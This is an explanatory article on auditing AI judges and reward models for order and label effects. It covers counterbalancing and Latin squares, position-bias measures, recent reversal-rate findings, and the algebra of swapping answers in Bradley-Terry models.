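# Counterbalanced experimental design for auditing reward models and AI judges

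## What are AI judges and reward models, and what is counterbalancing?

An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare, rank or score the outputs of other models. A reward model also scores or compares outputs, and developers use the results to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Both stand in for human readers, who are slow and expensive. Both can also give a different verdict when the same material is presented in a different order, which is called an order effect. Experimenters usually deal with order effects by counterbalancing, which means choosing the orders of presentation so that each thing being compared appears equally often under each condition that might bias the result. Agronomists and medical researchers developed most of the technique long before language models existed, and most of it also applies to AI judges and reward models.

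### Four ways for a model to evaluate text

In the simplest format, called pointwise scoring, the judge sees one question and one answer and gives a number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning, then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Pointwise scoring suits tasks that need an absolute mark. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, a judge grades a single student's solution against a reference answer and has to decide on partial credit.

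In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. The prompt instructs the judge to avoid position bias, disregard length and the assistants' names, explain itself briefly, and then choose A, B, or a tie. Such instructions are easy to include, but they don't guarantee that the judge will follow them. An answer's slot is its place in the prompt, and its label is the name it carries there ("A", or "Response 1"). Position bias is an order effect that favours a particular slot, whichever answer is in it.

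In list ranking, a model receives all the candidates in one prompt and returns them in ranked order. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that scores and ranks all candidates in one call, and contrasts this with scoring n answers singly, where the number of calls grows in proportion to n, and comparing every pair, where it grows with the square of n. Ten answers need ten calls for single scoring and 45 for pairs, or 90 if each pair runs in both orders. However, ten answers can appear in a single ranking prompt in more than 3.6 million orders.

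In the remaining format, the judge again reads a single answer, but the prompt also contains a rubric that lists and describes the permitted scores, and the judge picks the description that fits. Position bias can occur even with only one answer to read. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the task is a multiple-choice question with the scores as its options, and they found that judges favour options in certain positions on the list. "Rubric" is also used more loosely to mean a checklist of criteria. One of Lambert's examples lists ten criteria for a request about museum artifacts, the first being whether the response includes exactly five artifacts. An auditor can reorder these criteria too.

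For an audit, the contents of a judge's prompt matter more than whether its output is a number or a choice, because a judge that scores each answer separately may still have read them together. For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a reward model that gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10 but can read several answers in the same prompt. They shuffle the answers before sampling, partly to avoid position bias, and then add up the scores from several runs.

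### Two kinds of reward model

The most common reward model, as Lambert describes it, is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. It is trained on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Once trained, it scores each answer from a prompt containing only the request and that answer, so a competing answer's content and position cannot affect the score.

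Other reward models take both answers at once. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) writes the two kinds as functions, with *p* for the prompt and τ for a response:

$$R^{\text{point}}(p,\tau) = r \qquad\qquad R^{\text{pair}}(p,\tau_1,\tau_2) = \tau^*$$

Here *r* is a score and τ* is the preferred response. The definition of the pairwise function does not ensure that it picks the same response when τ₁ and τ₂ change places.

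Scoring answers alone rules out this whole class of problem, but people still use models that compare answers, partly because comparison better distinguishes answers of similar quality. *RRC* (2026) describes an experiment with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement in words, trained to grade single answers. Its grades were nearly always close to certain, so they did little to separate similar answers. Comparison gives a more informative signal, but *IRPM* (2026) notes that relative preferences have to be converted into calibrated scores before reinforcement learning can use them.

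Benchmarks such as MT-Bench use the verdicts to rank models. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one request, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top-scoring one; the answering model stays unchanged. Rejection sampling instead fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answers. Lambert reports that successful versions used 10 to 30 or more answers per request. Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly to update the model's weights. Developers also have AI judges label pairs of answers as training data for reward models. An order effect in the judge then adds noise to the labels, or a systematic error if answers from one source always came first.

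### The Bradley-Terry model and log-odds

Comparisons produce wins and losses, and something has to convert these into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer *i* a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

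$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = r_i - r_j$$

If two answers score 2.1 and 1.0, the higher-scoring answer is preferred with probability 0.75, or odds of three to one, because the difference of 1.1 is about the natural logarithm of 3. Scores of 7.1 and 6.0 would give the same probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in general, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one request leaves every preference probability unchanged. Equal scores on two different requests therefore need not mean equal quality. The same text describes the training of a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Training adjusts the scores until the preferences in the data are as probable as the model can make them.

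Log-odds are also a convenient scale for order effects. Suppose that standing in the first slot adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds. The better answer in the example then wins with probability 0.83 when it stands first and 0.65 when it stands second. For an answer that already wins 99% of the time, adding 0.5 raises the figure only to 99.4%. A constant effect in log-odds therefore looks large in percentages for close pairs and negligible for lopsided ones. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the slot. It assumes that the verdict depends only on the two scores, so an analyst who suspects an order effect has to add a term for it or balance the orders.

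### The vocabulary of experiments

Suppose a judge compares two essays on what drove industrial growth in Britain, one arguing for canals and the other for railways. The experimenter suspects that the order of the essays matters, and also wonders whether the judge should write an explanation before giving its verdict. Essay order and whether the judge explains first are both factors, which are things the experimenter deliberately varies. The settings of a factor are its levels. Two factors with two levels each give four combinations, called conditions, and an experiment that runs all of them is a factorial experiment. The invented figures below give the share of verdicts that went to the canal essay.

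| | Canal essay in first slot | Canal essay in second slot |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80% | 50% |
| Explanation, then verdict | 70% | 60% |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes on average over the levels of the other factors. The averages for the two orders are 75% and 55%, so order has a main effect of 20 percentage points. The averages with and without the explanation are both 65%, so the explanation has a main effect of zero. The explanation still matters, because it cuts the order effect from 30 points to 10. This is called an interaction, which means that the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale, because the same change in log-odds can be a different number of percentage points at different starting percentages.

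Two factors are confounded when the design always varies them together. In the usual comparison prompt, the answer in the first slot is also labelled "A". If the canal essay does better there, the judge may favour the first slot or the letter, and more calls with the same template would not show which. If the experimenter runs only one order, the slot is also confounded with the essay itself.

Carryover is the effect of an earlier item or rating on a later rating. For example, an AI judge that marks several essays in one conversation may score an essay too high because the one before it was very poor.

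Counterbalancing the two essays means placing the canal essay first in half the calls and second in the other half. A constant bias towards the first slot then helps each essay equally often, so it cancels out in the average log-odds, though it remains in each individual verdict.

### Where counterbalancing came from

Counterbalancing was in use before its theory was developed. *Latin squares* (Bailey, 2019), a lecture on the history of the subject, describes a feeding trial that François Cretté de Palluel reported in 1790. Sixteen sheep of four breeds were fed four diets (potatoes, turnips, beets, or oats and peas) and were slaughtered on four dates. Each diet occurred once in every breed and once on every date. This arrangement is a Latin square, a K by K table in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column.

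The statistician R. A. Fisher made the Latin square a standard tool while working at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station he joined in 1919. Fertility and weeds tend to vary in streaks along the directions in which a field has been farmed, so a crop variety sown in a single strip might do best because of its soil. A Latin square gives each variety one plot in every row and every column, so a streak in either direction affects all the varieties equally. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) set out the principles for making experiments more precise and obtaining a valid estimate of error. Experimenters in Ireland and Denmark had already used systematic squares, but Fisher wanted the square drawn at random from all the possible ones, because the estimate of error depends on that randomness. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"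 by R.A. Fisher*, remarks that in 1926 Fisher could not have pointed to one successful experiment designed and analysed this way. The methods still spread quickly. Much of the vocabulary above comes from the same few years, and Speed traces the first published analysis of variance table, with its main effects and interactions, to a 1923 paper.

Experiments with human judges need counterbalancing, just as crop trials do. The textbook chapter *Row-Column Designs* discusses a tasting in which eight judges each try four wines. In the original plan, seven of the eight judges taste wine 4 first or second. By the fourth glass, judges may be cheerful and mark generously, or bored and mark harshly, and either would bias the comparison of wine 4 with the other wines. The chapter's solution is to join two Latin squares side by side, so that two judges taste each wine in each position.

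Medicine applied the idea to crossover trials, in which each patient takes several treatments in succession and so serves as their own control. The University of Southampton describes the rows and columns of the square in this setting as subject and order of treatment. One drug may still be acting when the next begins, so doctors often leave a gap, called a washout period, to let it fade. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, offered a way to handle this carryover in the design itself. In a Williams square, each treatment also follows every other treatment equally often, which lets the analyst estimate the carryover and correct for it. This balance takes n sequences when the number of treatments n is even and 2n when it is odd, so four treatments need four sequences and five need ten.

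### What is different about a model

A language model is in some respects an easier subject to test than a sheep or a patient, because each call can start from an empty context. The previous comparison does not affect the next one, so the evaluator needs no washout period, unless the comparisons run in one conversation or the judge has stored memory. Carryover also becomes a concern when several items share a prompt.

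A model can also judge the same item many times without remembering earlier readings, so it can read the canal and railway essays in both orders. Xu and colleagues had six models score each item under ten different orderings of a five-point rubric. A plot grows only one crop in a season, and a person can taste a wine for the first time only once. Fisher needed the Latin square because no plot could take every treatment at once. Someone auditing a model can often run every order on every item, at least while there are few orders, and the main obstacle is cost.

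Repetition also has limits. Evaluators often set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Lambert calls this a common trick for reducing the variance of ratings. The judge will then usually return the same verdict for the same prompt, and any order effect will repeat too, so agreement among the repeats is not evidence against bias. Even a hundred verdicts on the canal and railway essays show only how the judge treats that pair. The experimenter needs more essays to learn how it treats essays in general.

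## Where do order and label effects enter, and how large are they?

Order effects can enter through the sequence of the candidate answers, the rubric scores, the criteria, any worked examples in the judge's prompt, or the material inside each answer. Label effects can enter through the labels chosen for the answers and scores. Researchers have mostly measured what happens when two answers swap places. In that test, recent judges change from 7% to more than half of their verdicts, depending on the judge and on how close the answers are in quality.

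### The entry points

The best-known source of order effects is the slot each candidate answer occupies. The two slots are never quite equivalent, because a language model processes text from beginning to end. A judge therefore has the first answer in context when it processes the second, but not the reverse.

Each answer also needs a label. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same answer pairs under three sets of labels. The pairs came from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer of each pair is objectively correct. When the answers were swapped, the judge changed its pick on 51% of pairs with the labels X and Y, 70% with A and B, and 78% with 1 and 2. Each label stayed with its slot during the swap, so these results can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

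The order of the permitted scores can also affect a judge that marks a single answer against a rubric, as Xu and colleagues found. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related task in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted 200 sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant very positive, changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the classifications, depending on the model. The reversal moved "very positive" from the end of the list to the start and changed its number from 5 to 1, so the effects of position and number are confounded.

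The prompts in that experiment also included 25 worked examples. Reordering them changed 10% to 33% of the classifications, and moving some or all of them after the sentence to be classified changed 13.5% to 61.5%. These ranges are higher partly because a sentence counted as changed if any of several rearrangements changed its class. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest figure, and its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all the examples came last. Classifying film reviews is a better-defined task than judging AI answers, but many judge prompts also contain graded examples.

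Judge prompts often ask for marks on several criteria at once, such as accuracy and clarity. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria also shifts the marks, and they treat this as separate from the bias that comes from the list of possible scores. Carryover is a plausible cause, since the accuracy mark is already in the judge's context when it generates the clarity mark.

Finally, the order of material within an answer can affect the verdict. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it, adjusting the wording slightly to fit. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with added terms for ties and presentation order, to estimate each placement's share of preference. A share of 25% would mean indifference. Human readers gave the version with the advertisement at the end 28% when it was unlabelled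 and 36% when it was labelled as advertising. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 69% and 85%, respectively. Unlike swapping two candidates, moving material within an answer can make the answer better or worse, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error. Showing that the judge gives placement too much weight requires a reference such as the human ratings.

### Why single-answer reward models have no candidate slots

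A reward model that scores answers singly, which *GRAM* (2025) calls discriminative, gives each response *y* to a request *x* its own score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Any comparison is a subtraction that happens outside the model:

$$r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2) = -\left[r_\phi(x,y_2) - r_\phi(x,y_1)\right]$$

When a reward model scores each answer separately, swapping the two answers only changes the sign of the score difference, so the same answer always wins. A swap test on such a model always gives perfect consistency and wastes computing time. Passing the test is also not evidence of quality, since a reward model that scored answers purely by length would pass.

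An auditor can still reorder parts of the text the model reads, such as five independent reasons listed in an answer, or the source documents in a request to summarize them. If the reward model works from a written prompt, the auditor can also reorder the rubric scores, criteria and examples in that prompt. The experiments on film reviews and advertisements suggest that these changes could matter, but those experiments tested general language models, not discriminative reward models.

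### Measures of position bias

The usual test, which dates back to MT-Bench in 2023, presents each pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict reverses. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines three measures based on this test.

Repetition stability shows whether a judge gives the same verdict when nothing changes. For each of *N* prompts, the analyst takes the most common choice among the repeated runs and calculates its share of the runs, then averages over prompts. With $n_j$ runs of prompt *j*, of which $|C^j_k|$ gave choice *k*:

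$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_j}\max_k |C^j_k|$$

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, or calls a tie in both. For longer lists, the judge must pick the same winner in every order tested.

Preference fairness shows which way the inconsistent verdicts lean. Let *p* be the number of pairs on which the judge leans towards the first slot (primacy) and *r* the number on which it leans towards the second (recency). Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs before subtracting, but the weights cancel:

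$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p} - p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p} = \frac{r^2-p^2}{r+p} = r-p$$

They then rescale the result to run from −1 (every verdict favours the first slot) to 1 (every verdict favours the second). For *n* pairs, the score is $(r-p)/n$. Despite the measure's name, zero is the fair score.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and isn't allowed to call a tie. It picks the same answer both times on 80 pairs, the first slot both times on 5, and the second slot both times on 15.

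| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Position consistency | 80/100 | 0.80 |
| Reversal rate, often called the flip rate | (5 + 15)/100 | 0.20 |
| Preference fairness | (15 − 5)/100 | 0.10 |
| Distance of the first slot's share of wins from one half | 0.50 − 90/200 | 0.05 |

Without ties, the last measure is always half the size of preference fairness. Both would be zero if the 20 reversals split evenly between the slots, even though the judge would still contradict itself on a fifth of the pairs. The reversal rate counts those contradictions but doesn't show the direction of the bias.

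Shi and colleagues applied their measures to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, in more than 150,000 evaluations. They compared each candidate's answers with those of a fixed baseline on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks. To measure repetition stability, they ran a sample of prompts three times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o had a stability of 1.00 on MT-Bench but a position consistency of only 0.76. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on about a quarter of the pairs, even though repeating the same prompt almost never did.

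The preference for one slot also varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a preference fairness of 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13. Prompt length made little difference. In a smaller test with three candidates, GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 to 0.34, although part of any such fall occurs simply because three orders have to agree instead of two. Nearly all these models are now outdated, so the study's measures are more useful today than its figures.

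### Recent figures

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced SAGE, a test suite that needs no human labels because it checks only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. In a preliminary test of three small judges on 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%.

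In the main test, 13 judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, taking every pair in both orders. A judge was counted as inconsistent on a pair if its verdict changed with the order, including from a win to a tie. When the six answers came from models of very different ability, inconsistency ranged from 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28% for Claude 3 Haiku. When a single model had written all six, it ranged from 25% to 57%. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent 14% of the time on the easier, mixed-model set and 44% on the harder, single-model set. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so these percentages include some random variation as well as order effects.

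People were not much more consistent. In the same paper, 20 graduate students judged a sample of the questions, and inconsistency was 14.5% on the easier set and 33% on the harder one. Because different students read the two orders, these figures include disagreement between readers, which a single model judging twice doesn't have.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 16 judges at a temperature of zero and found median reversal rates of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, lower than the 25% to 50% they give for earlier studies. For a larger group of 21 judges, they also measured how far the first slot's share of wins on MT-Bench was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, which also had the highest agreement with itself on repeated runs, at 0.992.

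Figures for large models are higher on the advertisement benchmark. Ai and colleagues tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. On average, the judges failed to give matching verdicts on 31% of comparisons after the two answers were swapped, and the most consistent judge failed on 24%. The average was 29% when the advertisement was labeled and 34% when it was not. Most of these comparisons are close because the two answers in each pair differ only in where the advertisement appears.

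Pairs that differ very little can still have a right answer. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text. The judge had to choose the sounder plan in both orders. If *c* is the share of pairs it gets right both times and *s* the share it gets right only once, the two accuracies the authors report are:

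$$\text{per-order accuracy} = c + \frac{s}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{both-orders accuracy} = c$$

The gap between per-order accuracy and both-orders accuracy is half the reversal rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a per-order accuracy of about 66% and a both-orders accuracy of 43%, so it reversed on roughly 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86% to 88% per order and 78% to 79% in both, so they reversed on about one pair in six. (Fable 5's scores use Opus 5's verdicts for the 7.8% of pairs that Fable 5 declined to judge.) The newer models clearly reverse less often, but one pair in six is still a lot for a judge choosing between research plans. The benchmark leaves out pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, which probably raises all of these reversal rates.

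Claude Opus 4.6's results show that order effects on one benchmark can be a poor guide to those on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the share of MT-Bench comparisons in which it chose the first slot was within 0.004 of one half. On the tampered experiments, it reversed its choice on nearly half the pairs when the order was swapped. When models in that study were right in only one of the two orders, it was usually the one with the original plan in the first slot.

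The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the effect of swapping answer order on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer in 273 of 329 biased cases and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of 908 and the first in only one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A fixed correction for second-answer bias, estimated on SummEval, would presumably have made its verdicts on those questions worse.

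### Judges that reason first

Reasoning before the verdict reduces order effects but doesn't remove them. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off and on, on a sample of 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Average position consistency rose from 83% to 91%, so reversals fell by about half. Consistency rose from 76% to 96% on reasoning problems but stayed at 95% on ordinary chat.

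Feng and colleagues varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned and found only a minor improvement. Having the judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers cut inconsistency by 16%. Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all show a first-slot distance below 0.05 because these models are built to reason, but only Gemini did. The researchers had switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable, so the result is only weak evidence of how these models judge when they can reason first.

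Researchers disagree about what a reversal means. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, take it as a sign that the judge is guessing at random, but the tampered experiments suggest otherwise. Ebadian and colleagues collected the cases in which a judge was right in only one order and had another model check whether the judge's written explanation identified the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6's explanations did so in 92% of cases. The checking model was given the flaw in advance and may have been too lenient, but pure guessing would be unlikely to produce so many correct explanations. The judge could evidently find the flaw, but whether it did so, or gave the flaw enough weight, depended on which plan it read first.

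Order also had effects that auditors would miss if they recorded only the winner. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound plan came second. This pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

How an evaluator extracts the verdict can change the measured bias. The evaluator can let the judge write its response and then find the verdict in the text. Another method uses less compute because the judge generates no text. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels as its first token (a word or part of a word) and records the more probable label as the verdict. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted labels, has the same effect.

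Villuri and colleagues prompted three Qwen3 judges to answer with exactly one character, but on 12% to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs, depending on the model, the judges would have begun with something other than a label. Extracting a verdict without having the judge write out its response still produces a label for such pairs. Across 924 such pairs, the extracted verdicts reversed after a swap 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their responses to the same pairs. In 827 of the 829 reversals among the extracted verdicts, the first slot was chosen both times.

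The 42-percentage-point difference applies only to pairs where the judge would not have started with a label. Over a whole benchmark, the largest difference was 22 points, for Qwen3-8B with the labels X and Y, where the measured reversal rate was 73% instead of 51%. Two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, almost always started with a label, and their reversal rates hardly changed.

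An evaluator who checked the lower-compute method against known answers could easily conclude that it was harmless. A method that always returns the first slot is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% overall. The Qwen3 judges also scored close to 50% on these pairs when they wrote out their responses, because they couldn't identify the correct answers. The choice of method therefore changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most.

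Even when a judge's first token is a label, it may not be the final verdict. Some judges began with one label and then chose the other, on up to 5.5% of the pairs Villuri and colleagues checked. They recommend reporting how often the judge begins with a label, which can be measured in one low-compute pass without known answers. They also suggest generating full responses only where the judge doesn't begin with a label, which saved 85.5% of the generation in their tests. They found no published position-bias figure that used the first-token method, but AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark, computes its main win rate from the probabilities of a single token.

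### Comparing reward models and their training

There is less evidence on reward models than on general-purpose judges, but it shows the same problem in those that compare answers. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a reward model that compares videos, reversed its preference on 30% of pairs in one benchmark and 10% in another.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares the accuracy of several reward models with the answers in their original order and with every pair swapped. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, RRM-7B scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have switched between right and wrong. Its average over both orders was 52.7%, barely above chance. The accuracy of the paper's own model, Rubric-ARM, varied by 1.3 points on average over six tests,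 compared with 22 for RRM-7B.

A small gap between accuracy before and after swapping the answers is weak evidence of consistency, so auditors need to check each pair for a reversal. Suppose the better answer comes first in exactly half the pairs and the reward model always picks the first answer. It will score 50% both before and after the swap, even though every preference reverses.

Order effects can also change during training. According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model that compares two answers favoured the later one after its initial fine-tuning, then moved towards choosing each position equally often during reinforcement learning. The split still varied from batch to batch until the developers added a weighting for position bias. An even split, like a preference fairness of zero, is only weak evidence that order has no effect, because reversals in opposite directions cancel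 out.

Developers have several ways to train with swapped answers. *GRAM* feeds the reward model a second copy of the input with the answers swapped. Rubric-ARM's developers randomised the order when collecting rewards. *J1* (2025) describes a judge that receives a consistency reward only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, and *MJ1* (2026) applies the idea to a judge of images and text.

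Xu, Zhou and colleagues build the order swap into the learning algorithm. In the standard version, the judge writes several verdicts on one prompt, each verdict earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training reinforces verdicts that score above the group's average. Suppose the judge always picks the first slot and writes four verdicts in each order. The rewards are all 1 when the better answer comes first and all 0 when it comes second. Every verdict equals its own group's average, so neither group provides a learning signal. If the algorithm pools the two orders, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the standardised scores become +1 for correct verdicts and −1 for wrong ones, and training discourages the wrong verdicts. Xu, Zhou and colleagues add this pooled score to the ordinary one for each order, because the pooled score alone could reduce performance. They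 report that their method does better than approaches that only change the training data.

Training a model specifically to judge doesn't always make it more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared six trained judges with the models they started from, on the harder half of SAGE. Five became more consistent, including Skywork-Critic, whose inconsistency was 44%, against 57% for the Llama model it was trained from. JudgeLRM-3B's inconsistency rose from 69% to 76%, and Feng and colleagues suspect that biases in its training data are the cause. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of swapping, because the judges differ in many other ways.

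The evidence is thinnest on how order-biased labels affect a reward model trained on them. A direct test would have an AI judge label the same pairs once in a fixed order and once in balanced orders, then train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set of labels. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. The likely damage depends on the type of reward model. A model that compares answers could learn the judge's preference for a position if the training examples kept the answers in the order the judge saw. A model that scores answers individually gets no position information, so it could only learn features that correlated with position in the data, such as the style of a model whose answers always came first.

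## What does asking again with the answers swapped show?

A swap is the smallest counterbalanced design. It varies only the order of two answers, so each answer appears once in each slot. With both results, we can tell how strongly the judge prefers one answer and how strongly it favours a slot, which a single order can't separate. However, evaluators usually reduce the two results to one verdict, and the common ways of doing this lose information or distort the size of the preference.

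### The algebra of a swap

Let A and B stand for the answers themselves, whatever labels they carry in the prompt. Suppose the judge prefers A by a quality gap *g*, measured in log-odds, and the first slot adds a position bias *b* to the log-odds of whichever answer occupies it. The log-odds that A wins are then

$$L_1 = g + b \;\;\text{(A first)} \qquad\qquad L_2 = g - b \;\;\text{(A second)}$$

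Adding the two equations removes the bias, and subtracting them removes the gap:

$$g = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

A negative *b* means the judge favours the second slot. The gap reflects quality as this judge rates it, which may differ from real quality.

If the gap between A and B is 0.4 and the bias toward the first answer is 1.1, A's log-odds are 1.5 when it comes first, and it wins 82% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.7 and it wins 33% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the first order would see the 82% but could not tell what gap and bias produced it. A gap of 1.5 with no bias would give the same figure, and so would a gap of −0.5 with a bias of 2.0, in which case B is the better answer. More calls in the same order would measure the 82% more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

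A single verdict is a win or a loss, so it has no log-odds of its own. The evaluator needs the judge's probabilities, repeated calls or many pairs. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent random draws, the example has four possible outcomes:

| Winner with A first | Winner with A second | Probability | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 27.1% | A wins twice |
| B | B | 12.2% | B wins twice |
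| A | B | 54.6% | First slot wins twice |
| B | A | 6.1% | Second slot wins twice |

The ratio of the last two probabilities equals $e^{2b}$, so the counts of reversed verdicts give an estimate of the bias:

$$b \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{N_{\text{first slot twice}}}{N_{\text{second slot twice}}}$$

The gap doesn't appear in this formula, so an evaluator can pool pairs with very different gaps as long as the bias is the same for all of them.

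### What to do with the two verdicts

Evaluators rarely report *g* and *b*. They usually want one result per pair, and that result depends on how they combine the verdicts. A judge with the same gap and no bias would prefer A 59.9% of the time.

| Policy | Calls per pair | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 81.8% |
| A always second | 1 | 33.2% |
| One order, chosen at random | 1 | 57.5% on average |
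| Both orders, verdicts averaged | 2 | 57.5% |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 2 | 69.0% of the 39% of pairs that remain |
| Both orders, disagreements called ties | 2 | 27.1% wins, 60.7% ties, 12.2% losses |

Averaging comes close to the unbiased figure but falls slightly short of it, because the bias pulls the average towards 50%.

Dropping the disagreements discards about 61% of pairs and gives A 69% of the rest. Here the bias cancels completely, but an answer now has to win twice, which doubles the log-odds from 0.4 to 0.8. This method is also more likely to discard close pairs. With the same bias, a pair with a gap of 3 would be kept 86% of the time, compared with 39% for the pair in the example. A reward model would therefore be trained on relatively few close pairs.

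A common compromise is to count disagreements between the two orders as ties. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does this with GPT-5.1 as the judge, recording a win only when both orders agree. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 57.5%, the same as with averaging. If the evaluator reports only outright wins, A scores 27%, and if the evaluator excludes ties from the denominator, A scores 69% again. The same verdicts produce all three numbers, so a report needs to state how it counts ties.

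Calling these pairs ties can also be misleading. The judge in the example prefers A, but disagrees with itself because of position bias and chance. By chance alone, an unbiased judge with a gap of 0.4 would give different winners on 48% of pairs. The bias adds about 13 percentage points to that rate.

Showing each pair once in random order gives the same expected result as averaging both orders and uses half as many calls, but it doesn't reveal which verdicts depended on the order. A fixed number of calls can therefore be used to judge each pair twice or to judge twice as many pairs once. In the example, A's chance of winning is 24 points above its average in one order and 24 points below it in the other. If every pair had an order effect of that size, swapping would give a more precise overall win rate as long as the pairs' average chances of winning had a standard deviation below 24 points.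 If they varied more than that, judging new pairs would be more precise.

Pairs on which the orders disagree still contain information about quality. In the example, the judge usually picks whichever answer comes first. But its probability of picking A is 82% when A is first and 33% when B is first, which averages to more than 50%, so the two orders together favour A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much this information helps. They had Llama 3.1 8B give a short explanation and then choose the first answer, the second or a tie, on 2,985 RewardBench pairs in both orders. Combining the two verdicts scored 56.7%, with half credit for ties. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders and then taking the most likely verdict scored 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised the score from 57.5% to 78.1%.

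The two methods give the same result whenever the verdicts agree, so the whole improvement came from pairs that a stricter policy would have dropped or called ties. However, the mean squared error on RewardBench rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because naming a winner on a nearly balanced pair can be badly wrong. Keeping the average as a graded preference gave about the same accuracy with an error of 0.207 to 0.222. Llama 3.1 8B is an old and strongly biased judge, so the gain for a current model is likely to be smaller.

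### Order terms in Bradley-Terry models

An evaluator who wants to rank many models can put the order into the statistical model instead of choosing a policy for each pair. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one term per judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

Here *a* is +1 when *i* comes first and −1 when it comes second. The equation extends the swap algebra to all pairs at once.

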